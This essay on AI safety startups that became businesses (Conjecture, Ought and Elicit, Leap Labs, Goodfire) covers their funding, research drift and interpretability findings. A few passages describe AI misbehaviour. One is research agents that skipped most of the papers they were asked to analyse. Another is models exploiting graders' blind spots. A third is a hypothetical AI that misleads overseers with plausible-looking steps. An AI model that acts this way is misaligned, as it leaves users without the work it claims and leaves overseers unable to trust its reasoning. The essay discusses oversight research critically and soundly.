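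The second line of research was interpretability, with an emphasis on methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit to study, so the company's researchers tried several alternatives. Their "polytope lens" divides a network's possible internal states into regions and uses those regions as the units to explain, because the network behaves linearly within each one. In another project, they split the model's weight matrices into independent directions, ranked them by strength, and checked whether the strongest corresponded to recognisable topics.

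Conjecture also worked on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. If the training goes well, each entry stands for one concept that a person can name.

The third line was the history and philosophy of alignment, meant to recover ideas that the field had dropped too soon. Adam Shimi, who worked on this, also ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers. Refine had no connection to the commercial side and, judging by Shimi's retrospective, doesn't seem to have met its goals.

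None of this work had an obvious customer, and Conjecture published much of it for free on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. By default, the company kept findings secret until an internal review had cleared them, in case they helped someone build dangerous systems, so it may have done more research than it published.

Conjecture's November 2022 retrospective covered eight months of hiring, building infrastructure, exploring research agendas and raising investment, and described what the company would change. The founders thought they had put too much effort into polish and into the simulators essay, which experienced researchers had not found helpful. They were also unhappy with how long the polytope project took. Researchers had begun working in sprints of about two weeks, publishing preliminary results and moving on if they looked unpromising.

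### Cognitive emulation

Around the same time, Conjecture replaced most of this agenda with a plan it called cognitive emulation, which Leahy and Alfour published in early 2023. They wanted to build AI systems that reach their answers by steps a person could follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an explainer, gives the example of a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A conventional chess program may beat every human by examining millions of positions, but a person can't check its reasons for a move. A cognitive emulation would identify a weak pawn, form a plan to attack it and work through the likely replies.

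On its web page *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture proposed to train language models for narrow, predictable tasks and use them sparingly as components of systems that automate real office work. It would then use these systems to tackle harder tasks. Conjecture contrasted this with what it considered the risky default, in which a company trains one extremely capable model, makes it as general as possible, builds agents on top of it and gives them open access to tools.

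An insurer that wants to automate claims could use one small model to extract the date and amount from a customer's letter, ordinary software to compare them with the policy, and another model to draft a reply. If the reply is wrong, an employee can find the mistake by checking what each part passed to the next.

The safety was meant to come from knowing a system's limits in advance. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the agenda, Conjecture saw such systems as a simpler step towards alignment and didn't present them as the final answer. If people could be confident that a system was unable to do anything catastrophic, they would not have to establish that it had good goals. They could then use it to help align more powerful systems.

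This approach has serious difficulties. Each language model inside the system is still opaque, so the employee can check what it produced but not why. A lot of human expertise is also hard to write down. A chess master, for example, often sees the right move before she can explain it. Even if Conjecture solved both problems, it would have to sell its system to businesses that could instead use a general-purpose model, which might do the same job with less effort and improve every few months.

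Conjecture withheld the details under its secrecy policy, so outsiders had trouble judging whether it had answers. Readers asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it, and had received no reply months later. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki listed the main publications from the company's research page as the original proposal, a later roadmap, and a debate between Alfour and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. None of them is an experiment showing that a cognitive emulation works.

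### How much money it raised

Conjecture changed its agenda during a bad period for fundraising. The fullest public account is *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in June 2023 by two anonymous critics, one of them a technical safety researcher. They wrote that Conjecture had wanted to become an alignment research organisation and had tried to raise a second large round for this from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. The round largely failed, and the company turned more towards ordinary venture capital.

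Conjecture's leaders later confirmed that in August 2022 they had discussed their strategy with the FTX Future Fund's team and about fifteen people who helped distribute its money. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, twelve days before Conjecture published its retrospective. Conjecture lost a possible donor, and one of its investors lost their fortune.

The critics wrote at different points that venture capitalists had provided $10 million, that Conjecture received roughly $10 million in 2022, "primarily via commercial investment", and that it had raised at least $10 million in its last round. These figures are compatible if the company raised a little over $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors, with a smaller amount from donors. The critics noted that donors in the movement had given much less than the company asked for.

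The $10 million is unlikely to have funded Conjecture for the roughly four years it operated. If twenty people cost $250,000 each per year, including their computers, the money would last two years. The company probably had later investment or some revenue, or spent considerably less than this estimate, so $10 million is best treated as the figure for 2022 only.

### The 2023 critique

The critics' first complaint was about the quality of Conjecture's research. They thought its posts left assumptions unstated and picked evidence selectively, and that all of its public research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. They preferred the work of Redwood Research, a non-profit with a similar budget and equally inexperienced staff. They also thought Conjecture had grown too fast, reaching at least 22 people before it found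 a direction worth expanding.

The critics also worried about the investors. By their account, venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, and as far as they knew, many of its backers had little interest in alignment. The founders held a majority of the votes, but they would need more money and would have to show a path to profit to get it. If the $10 million bought that whole third, the company was worth about $30 million on paper. Investors hoping for ten times their money would need it to be worth $300 million. If it were valued at 15 times yearly revenue, that would require sales of $20 million a year.

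The critics also described how this could make AI more dangerous. If Conjecture found a successful product, a rival could copy it using a stronger model from a company such as OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train equally strong models itself or pay a frontier lab for access to its models, and either choice would speed up the race it wanted to slow. Its success would also encourage other investors to fund AI. The critics suggested a rule under which an outside board would take over the voting shares once the company passed a certain size or showed signs of approaching human-level AI.

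Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it used outdated information from confidential discussions and ignored the company's current direction. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. The critics responded that more than 90% of their post rested on public information and their own views.

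Conjecture's leaders also argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were driving the AI race because they wanted to build superintelligence, not because investors or the market forced them to. This doesn't answer the criticism of Conjecture's finances. If a frontier lab's founders and investors both want more powerful AI, their goals don't conflict, but Conjecture's founders wanted something that investors had no obvious reason to fund.

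The best objections came from a commenter who had spoken to current and former staff. The commenter asked how the critics knew that the investors didn't care about safety, and whether they had checked with any of them. This commenter believed the backers were fairly sympathetic by venture capital standards, and that Leahy had been direct with them about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. A second commenter replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists wanted profit unless somebody showed otherwise.

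The critics had some evidence that they couldn't publish. They wrote that several people who had spoken to investors or to Conjecture's leaders had described a pitch to investors that focused much more on products than the pitch to donors did. One safety researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors that the company was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety. The first commenter's sources contradicted this, and the commenter eventually concluded that it was hard to know who was right. Readers can't tell either. Investors may have fully understood the founders' motives and still expected to make a lot of money from a product.

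The evidence about the quality of the research is better. The same commenter knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on weight matrices and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and said that about three people had produced such results in two weeks. *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), by a researcher who joined Conjecture after a postdoc at Oxford, lists having "helped start the SAE boom" there among the decade's achievements. A former employee has reason to be generous, but sparse autoencoders did become one of the most widely used tools in interpretability. The critics judged the programme about six months after these early results, just before one of its short, preliminary projects became very important.

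By then the company had lost the people who did this research. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the switch to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, who was lead author on the sparse autoencoder post.

The critics first advised people not to work at Conjecture, but within days they softened this to a general preference for most other safety organisations. Their fear that Conjecture would join the AI race did not come true. It trained language models, but with a staff of around twenty it never became a serious competitor to the frontier labs.

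### From transcription to "cognitive software"

Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, came out in early 2023. It turned speech into text for individual subscribers and had little to do with alignment. The critics found it easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper, and it had several established competitors. They estimated that by June 2023 a third of the staff were working on products.

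Leahy (2024) marked the company's second anniversary by describing "a well oiled and professional company 20 strong", which had done research, trained models and advised politicians. That December, Leahy and Alfour (2024) published a roadmap for 2025 and beyond, now using the name "cognitive software". The accompanying product, Tactics, was a tool for building automated processes from steps that a person could review. Conjecture was still looking for partners for it in August 2025, and advertised it on its *Tactics* page as the foundation of cognitive emulation.

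Tactics suited the company much better than Verbalize. Its selling point was that people could check every step, so it came close to Ho's ideal of a business that depends on safety research. There is no public sign that businesses bought it in large numbers, but if they had, they would have been paying for Conjecture's main research programme.

The published research had thinned out long before. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page, which collects posts about the company, includes an internal survey of when staff expected human-level AI and how likely they thought human extinction was. As of March 2026, the list of latest articles on the company's website ended with the December 2024 roadmap. Exact yearly counts would mean little, because some of the published work came from two-week sprints and some research stayed secret, but the main items show the decline.

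| Year | Main public research and essays | Products and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Simulators, polytope lens, weight matrices, sparse autoencoders, secrecy policy | 8 people in March |
| 2023 | Cognitive emulation proposal, staff survey on AI risk | Verbalize; at least 22 people in June |
| 2024 | Anniversary post, transcript of a 2022 debate, *The Compendium* (on the dangers of the AI race), roadmap | 20 people in February |
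| 2025 | No new articles on the company's website | Tactics |
| 2026 | No new articles on the website by March | Leahy announces the end in March |

In June 2026, three months after Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, the company's website still described a team building language models and cognitive emulation, and the recruitment site Built In listed 17 employees and partnerships with leading enterprises. These descriptions are poor evidence that the company was still hiring or selling anything.

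Leahy had advised ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, before becoming its US director. At the end of 2024, he and Alfour were still setting out Conjecture's plans together in a roadmap. Black, the third founder, did not co-write it.

### Why the research changed

Investors probably didn't cause the first and largest change. Conjecture dropped most of its interpretability work within about eight months of announcing itself, before it had released a product and in the same year it raised its money. The founders also controlled the votes. An investor who wanted quick revenue might have liked the emphasis on office work, but would hardly have chosen a research programme that even sympathetic outsiders thought extremely difficult.

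The founders' views explain it better. They were disappointed with their early results, and Leahy had come to doubt the field. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that interpretability faced major barriers to making advanced AI safer and would probably be net dangerous by default. A founder who believes this has good reason to stop the work whether or not anyone will pay for it. Founder control protected Conjecture's researchers from investors, but it could not stop the founders from ending the work themselves.

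Losing the early funders had more effect on what Conjecture did next. Leahy had said at the start that enough donor money would change the strategy, and in 2022 the company tried to raise it. A successful round could have let Conjecture pursue cognitive emulation as pure research, and perhaps keep an interpretability team. After the round failed, the company needed an agenda that could also become a product. The timing makes it hard to separate the two causes, because a founder who has just failed to raise money from donors may find a saleable idea more convincing.

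The company's end had a similar mix of causes. Leahy had been campaigning for years by then. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, and published *The Compendium* with Alfour and others in 2024. If only governments can stop superintelligence, as he increasingly argued, running a software company is an indirect way to help. But a company with strong sales can usually find another chief executive. Conjecture had spent three years looking for a product that would fund its research, and was still advertising for partners seven months before Leahy announced its end.

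## Ought and Elicit: an alignment laboratory that became a research tool

Conjecture raised money from investors and then looked for a product. Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran on donations for six years and already had a popular product when it took investors' money in 2023. The product, Elicit, finds and summarises scientific papers. Ought turned Elicit into a separate company, and most of the staff moved there.

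Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had worked in a cognitive science laboratory at Stanford, founded Ought in 2017. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that considered the planned research relevant to alignment, gave it an early grant of $525,000. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also gave money.

### Splitting up a hard question

Ought studied what it called factored cognition, which a progress update (Ought, 2018) described as answering a difficult question by splitting the work into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the big picture. James Brady, who worked on Elicit, gives an example from medical research. To judge a drug trial, you might ask whether it used a placebo. To answer that, you find the paragraphs that mention placebos and ask of each one whether it says there was a placebo, which almost anyone can answer.

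This matters for AI because developers train models by rewarding good answers, which works only if somebody can recognise a good answer. If a very capable model recommends a thirty-year economic policy, people may be unable to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good. If the model had to work in small steps, people could check each step without judging the whole. Nobody knew whether hard questions could be split up this way without losing something important, and no customer would have paid to find out.

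Progress was slow at first. One early project, on predicting what people would conclude after long thought, took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time and, Ought admitted, produced little scientific gain. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought counted a claim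 as true only if every step passed.

The experiment produced 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Two other sets of rules gave 59% and 55%, not much better than chance.

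Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, rested on quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered across the review and wouldn't fit into a short quotation. A judge could therefore weigh the quotations sensibly and still get the wrong answer. Ought hoped to show that larger arguments would give better results, eventually for whole collections of books, but its later updates list no such experiment.

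### A product built on donations

In 2020 Ought announced $3.8 million in new donations, about two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. Ought worked on forecasting, then built Elicit in 2021. By then language models could attempt some of the small steps that Ought had been paying people to do. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit by the end of that year.

Ought had no investors, so they can't have caused this turn towards a product. The founders had also planned something like it from the start, when Open Philanthropy recorded that Ought expected to become more "application-driven" over time. When a reader suggested in 2022 that Ought should worry less about commercial success and more about safe design, it replied that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a product that sold.

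In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought explained how Elicit was supposed to help with safety. A developer can reward a model for its final results or supervise the steps it takes to reach them. Rewarding results encourages a model to exploit whatever its graders fail to notice. Ought thought that the industry would find it hard to abandon this approach once it was established, and that it was therefore crucial to promote the alternative early.

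*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), the last research paper before the separation, put this into practice. The researchers started with a simple series of steps for a language model, ran it on papers for which they already had correct answers, found the step that failed and split it into smaller steps. The share of correct descriptions of the placebo used in a trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. They also released ICE, free software for inspecting every step.

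### The separation and the money since

Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation. Ought's board (Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt) decided on the sale with help from lawyers and an independent valuation. The board reasoned that Elicit could raise more money and grow faster as a company, and that the shares Ought received made the sale financially prudent. The announcement doesn't give the price. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

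The loss of a major donor may have mattered, though the board didn't mention it. According to the EA Forum's page on Ought, the non-profit had received $5 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, more than from any other donor listed. The fund collapsed four months later.

Elicit began with $9 million from investors led by Fifty Years, a fund that backs science-based startups. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also invested. By February 2025, more than 400,000 researchers were using Elicit each month. It then raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, and said the money would help it expand beyond academic research.

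That valuation helps explain why. Under the assumptions in the worked budget above, Elicit would need revenue of about $67 million a year to give those investors ten times their money. Individuals have paid $12 or $49 a month for subscriptions. Even at the higher price, Elicit would need about 113,000 subscribers, equal to more than a quarter of its users in early 2025. Many academics are content with the free version, and a few large companies could bring in as much revenue as thousands of academics.

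Elicit has since concentrated on drug companies. In its investor update *What's going on in AI?* (2026), it reported agreements with about 30% of the top 20. It said its best market was health economics, where a drug company estimates whether a treatment is worth its cost and tries to persuade health authorities that it is. Elicit also sells to biologists choosing which drug targets to pursue. The published part of the update has no revenue figure.

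Elicit writes in the update that "we can't start with problems that don't have good revenue potential". It wants its early problems to resemble the ones it ultimately cares about, such as government decisions about AI, but it acknowledges that health economics is not central to managing the arrival of advanced AI.

### What Elicit has published

Elicit appears to have published only one research paper on supervising reasoning since the separation, within weeks of it. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) split a model's summary of scientific papers into separate claims and had a model check each against its source. When they asked GPT-4 to find and correct all its own mistakes at once, the number of unsupported claims detected went up. When they gave it criticism of each claim separately, their estimate fell from 0.84 unsupported claims per summary to 0.46. The same kind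 of automatic checker supplied the criticism and counted the remaining errors, so the real improvement may be smaller.

George and Stuhlmüller presented this as a small step towards supervising systems that outperform people. They had also tried hiring non-experts to check academic claims, who agreed with one another on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

| Period | Research on splitting up or supervising reasoning | Other main output |
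|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020, Ought | Prototype software, experiments with people, the film review study | Study of predicting slow judgments |
| 2021 to August 2023, Ought | *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, ICE and a tutorial, *Iterated Decomposition* | Forecasting work, Elicit |
| September 2023 to 2024, Elicit | *Factored Verification* | Four essays on the company's mission and safety |
| 2025–2026, Elicit | No comparable paper | Three essays, product evaluations, a drug development benchmark |

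The subject of the research has changed as well as the amount. Ought studied whether splitting up a question works at all, and published results that were unfavorable to its own idea. Elicit mostly measures how well its product performs. It tested its search and screening against 994 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* has 40 tasks based on 26 cases of bad reasoning in the life sciences. The subject is useful, but Elicit wrote the test and its own agent came first. Even Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, an essay about a general weakness of AI models, opens with clinical trials and drug launches.

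Elicit's product still uses the original idea, and the company lists splitting up tasks and supervising steps among its main techniques. Its engineers have probably learnt a good deal that they haven't published. By the definition used here, the company's public research has drifted from the gap it was founded to fill, but its approach to building software has drifted much less. The founders' plans and the arrival of capable language models explain the move to a product. The later concentration on drug companies is easier to attribute to customers and the need for revenue.

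### Whether a research tool can help oversee advanced AI

Elicit argues that its product itself contributes to safety. In its October 2023 essay *Elicit and AI Safety*, the company said it would show people a working system built from steps they could inspect. It said users would learn to demand such systems, other companies would learn to build them, and frontier labs would support them.

In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller described asking several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked afterwards how many they had really analysed, the replies he got indicated that they had not done what he asked. Elicit's agent avoids this problem by writing a short program that sends each paper to a model. Ordinary software runs the program, so a user can be sure that paper 99 got the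 same treatment as paper 5. This is a good safeguard against an agent skipping work, but the model that reads each paper is still opaque.

Overseeing advanced AI would also require checks that work when nobody knows the right answer. Reppert and colleagues could find faulty steps because they had the correct answers. Elicit's work for drug companies is a better test, since nobody can easily check an estimate of a disease's total cost to society. But such estimates can be compared with a lot of clinical data, and Elicit concedes that the hardest decisions about governments and alignment have no such data behind them.

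Small errors also add up. George and Stuhlmüller calculated the chance that a summary is correct by multiplying the chances for its claims, assuming errors are independent. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A long piece of reasoning might have thousands of steps, so each check would have to be extremely reliable or the system would need some other way to catch mistakes.

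Jungwon Byun, Elicit's other founder, no longer thinks reading every step in order is enough. She said in the same interview that working on ICE had taught the team that this was inefficient and didn't scale. She would rather test whether an answer is consistent with other answers, or how much it changes when an assumption changes. Stuhlmüller thinks such checks are very underdeveloped outside mathematics. This change of mind is sensible, but it means the founders themselves now think the method Ought set out to test is insufficient.

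The most important condition is that the checks still work against a system that is trying to mislead people. A scientist using Elicit mostly has to worry about careless mistakes and made-up claims, but an AI with its own aims could choose steps that each look reasonable and still lead to a false conclusion. Ought's film review experiment came closer to testing for this danger than anything Elicit has published since, because its experts had to argue for false claims, and the judges often missed the flaw. Scientists' satisfaction with Elicit is little evidence of how well they would notice deliberate deception. Elicit could test this by planting misleading steps in its reports and counting how many its users catch.

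Frontier labs would also have to adopt the approach. Stuhlmüller said in 2026 that the leading models were still trained on outcomes, and he suspected that labs did little to evaluate the reasoning process, though he called this speculation. Elicit isn't training its own foundation model, so it can influence training only by persuading others. Stuhlmüller noticed that Anthropic had released a workflow feature with some similar properties, but Anthropic had good commercial reasons to do that anyway, since customers want agents that complete their tasks.

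Elicit's other safety argument is that better reasoning will help people make wiser decisions about AI. This doesn't require any lab to change how it trains models, but it depends on who uses the product. In 2022 Ought conceded that Elicit might slightly speed up AI development. It said it would shift the balance toward safety by supporting safety researchers, but admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well. Elicit now plans to expand quickly into policy and government while it is still proving itself in health economics.

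### Leap Laboratories

Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs), a London startup, moved from studying AI models to helping scientists without a non-profit stage in between. It first planned to build a "universal interpretability engine". According to its founding post, the engine would take in any AI model, ideally with its training data, and explain in terms a person could understand what the model had learned.

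By 2025 Leap was using interpretability to find patterns in scientific data. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that combines machine learning with interpretability. If a model learns to predict which crops survive a drought, for example, a biologist might learn something new about the crops from an explanation of how the model does it. Like Goodfire, which also works for scientific customers, Leap found a use for interpretability that someone might pay for.

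The founders may simply have preferred this work. Jessica Rumbelow, writing as jessica mary, has said she sees faster scientific discovery as the real promise of AI. The company's sales pitch, as listed by The AI Conference, was about the trillions research teams lose on failed experiments. The company reported two discoveries, eleven collaborations and its first talks about an industry pilot.

Some of Leap's methods could still help people inspect dangerous models. But a biologist who has learnt something useful about crops from a model has no reason to pay for an explanation of the rest of it, and a model trained only on crop data has no hidden dangerous behaviour to find.

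## Goodfire: selling interpretability

Like Leap Labs, Goodfire helps scientists extract knowledge from AI models. It has raised far more money than Leap Labs, and it still publishes research on how neural networks work in general. Eric Ho, whose 2023 essay made the financial case for safety companies, runs Goodfire in San Francisco. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) introduced the company as a public benefit corporation that aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

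Goodfire was founded to address two problems. AI companies were releasing models whose inner workings nobody understood, and researchers studying those workings had produced few tools that an ordinary developer could use. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who later joined Goodfire, endorsed the company at its launch as the best team to turn the research into something practical. Good tools would partly address these problems, so selling products isn't in itself a sign of drift. Goodfire would drift if it stopped trying to understand models in general and studied only what its customers asked about.

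### Three rounds in eighteen months

Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first round, of $7 million, in August 2024, and Menlo Ventures led the second, of $50 million, in April 2025. Anthropic also took part in the second round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of research "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic trains frontier models and studies their internals itself, so it could benefit from Goodfire's findings even if its shares in the company never rose in value. This gives it a reason to be patient that an ordinary venture fund lacks.

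B Capital led the third round in February 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives the amount as $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Lightspeed and Menlo invested again, and the other backers included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | What Goodfire was offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Planned tools for debugging and editing models |
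| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform for reading and steering models |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | A "model design environment", custom models, scientific discovery |

Goodfire has raised $207 million in total, about twenty times what Conjecture raised in 2022. In the worked budget above, a valuation equal to Goodfire's meant a revenue target of at least $830 million a year. Goodfire gave no revenue figure when it announced the round.

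### From Ember to custom models

Goodfire released Ember in December 2024. It used sparse autoencoders, the technique that Conjecture's researchers had helped start, to list the concepts inside a model. A developer could look up a concept and strengthen or weaken it while the model was running. For example, a bank might strengthen the concept of formal language in its chatbot. Deng had pitched this kind of control as a way to avoid expensive retraining and endless rewriting of prompts.

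Goodfire also worked with Haize Labs on using the same controls for safety research, to probe models for weaknesses. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed the concepts associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, because customers could have misused them. Those are the concepts a safety researcher would most want to study, so Goodfire let researchers apply for access.

Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models as open source in January 2025, according to its list of company posts. This was generous to other researchers, but it also meant that a capable engineer could rebuild some of Ember without paying. Prompting was also a cheaper alternative to Ember. For example, a bank that wants a more formal chatbot can usually get one by asking for formal language in the prompt.

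When Goodfire announced its third funding round a year later, it no longer mentioned Ember. Instead, it described a "model design environment", a set of interpretability tools for examining models and their training data, changing how the models behave and monitoring them in use. Goodfire's researchers use it, as do customers working with Goodfire's staff. The company said it was taking on a few "design partners" who wanted custom models built to be interpretable. It also reported halving a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability during training, a use of the technique that other safety researchers have disputed.

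This is closer to expert consulting than to a subscription. Suppose a hospital has a model that reads scans well in one building and badly in another. Goodfire's staff could look inside the model and find that it relies on the make of the scanner. The hospital has a clear reason to pay for that work, and a cheap prompt can't replace it. But each contract takes time that skilled researchers might otherwise spend on basic research, and a company that works this way will struggle to reach $830 million in revenue.

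Goodfire seems to be preparing for larger customers. In May 2026 it announced that it had passed SOC 2 Type II, a security audit that big companies often require of their suppliers. By November its website divided its products into those for language models and those for the life sciences.

### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

Goodfire's best-known scientific result came from studying a model built by Prima Mente and trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes behave. Goodfire examined how the model detected Alzheimer's disease and traced its success to a class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) that researchers had not used for Alzheimer's before. Goodfire published the study in January 2026 and called it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

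An explanation of this kind is more useful to a doctor than the model's prediction alone. If a model predicts that a patient probably has Alzheimer's and nobody knows why, the doctor can only trust the prediction or ignore it. Once researchers know which sign the model uses, they can measure that sign in new patients and see whether it still predicts the disease. McGrath had tried the idea earlier in chess, as co-author of a paper in which researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

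Goodfire names Prima Mente, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organisation Arc Institute as partners. It hasn't published the terms, and a partner might pay a fee, share the rights to a discovery, or only supply a model and data. Prima Mente has the clearest commercial motive, since a reliable test for Alzheimer's would be valuable. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2, Arc's DNA model, but such concepts may not earn anyone money for years. Goodfire's investors pay for whatever part of this work its partners don't.

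Scientific work also gives interpretability researchers a way to find out that they are wrong, which they usually lack. If Goodfire misread the model, the biomarker should fail in new patients. A researcher who thinks they have found the part of a chatbot that represents honesty has no such outside check. The results carry over to safety only partly, because there is no reason to expect a DNA model to hide how it works.

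### Are neural networks "already clean"?

Goodfire has also published basic research that no hospital or software company would have commissioned. The most prominent example began as a 26,000-word essay in October 2026.

A neuron in a neural network is a unit that takes in numbers from earlier in the network and outputs one number. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable concept, but they kept finding neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. The most famous, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever they won't interfere. If that is right, studying single neurons is nearly hopeless, and researchers first need to separate the concepts with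 another network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its own evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this as superposition, with the network storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now thinks that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he also has a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which is that both images contain a V shape.

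He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable, though the smallest should have been the hardest to interpret if superposition were the main cause of the problem. The smallest networks' neurons instead covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

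His evidence is less complete for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes many of the apparently unrelated jobs to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

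These percentages depend on judgement. A researcher has to decide how weak a response can be and still count, since a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general. The researcher also has to decide whether two similar idioms in different languages are one thing or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the figures as rough.

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters by setting the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' outputs to zero each time the model processed text. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. So a researcher might be able to explain most of what these neurons do by studying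 less than a tenth of their activity.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. In one of three tests of the descriptions, another model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another, the model could write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

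In the remaining, harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the language model worse, and then replaced the neuron's output with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which is impressive for a short English description of something a network learnt by itself. But it leaves about a quarter of the neuron's effect unexplained, and a single answer from a language model may depend on hundreds of neurons.

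The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, most people could pick a passage about Denver out of a pile of random passages. Separating Denver from Salt Lake City would be a better test of the description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous commenter testingthewaters (2026) raised the possibility that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and asked for tests on nonsense, attempts to break a model's safety rules, and patterns new to the model. The choice of texts matters for safety because dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare. A model could lose a mechanism that it uses once in 100,000 conversations and still predict ordinary text almost as well.

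### The objections

The essay had drawn strong reactions before the paper came out. One researcher called it a historic moment for science, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture.

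The November paper partly answers Potts, since it reports experiments that others can repeat. It does much less to answer Hilton, because his 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could correctly label nearly every part in a radio and still not know how the parts together turn a signal into music. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

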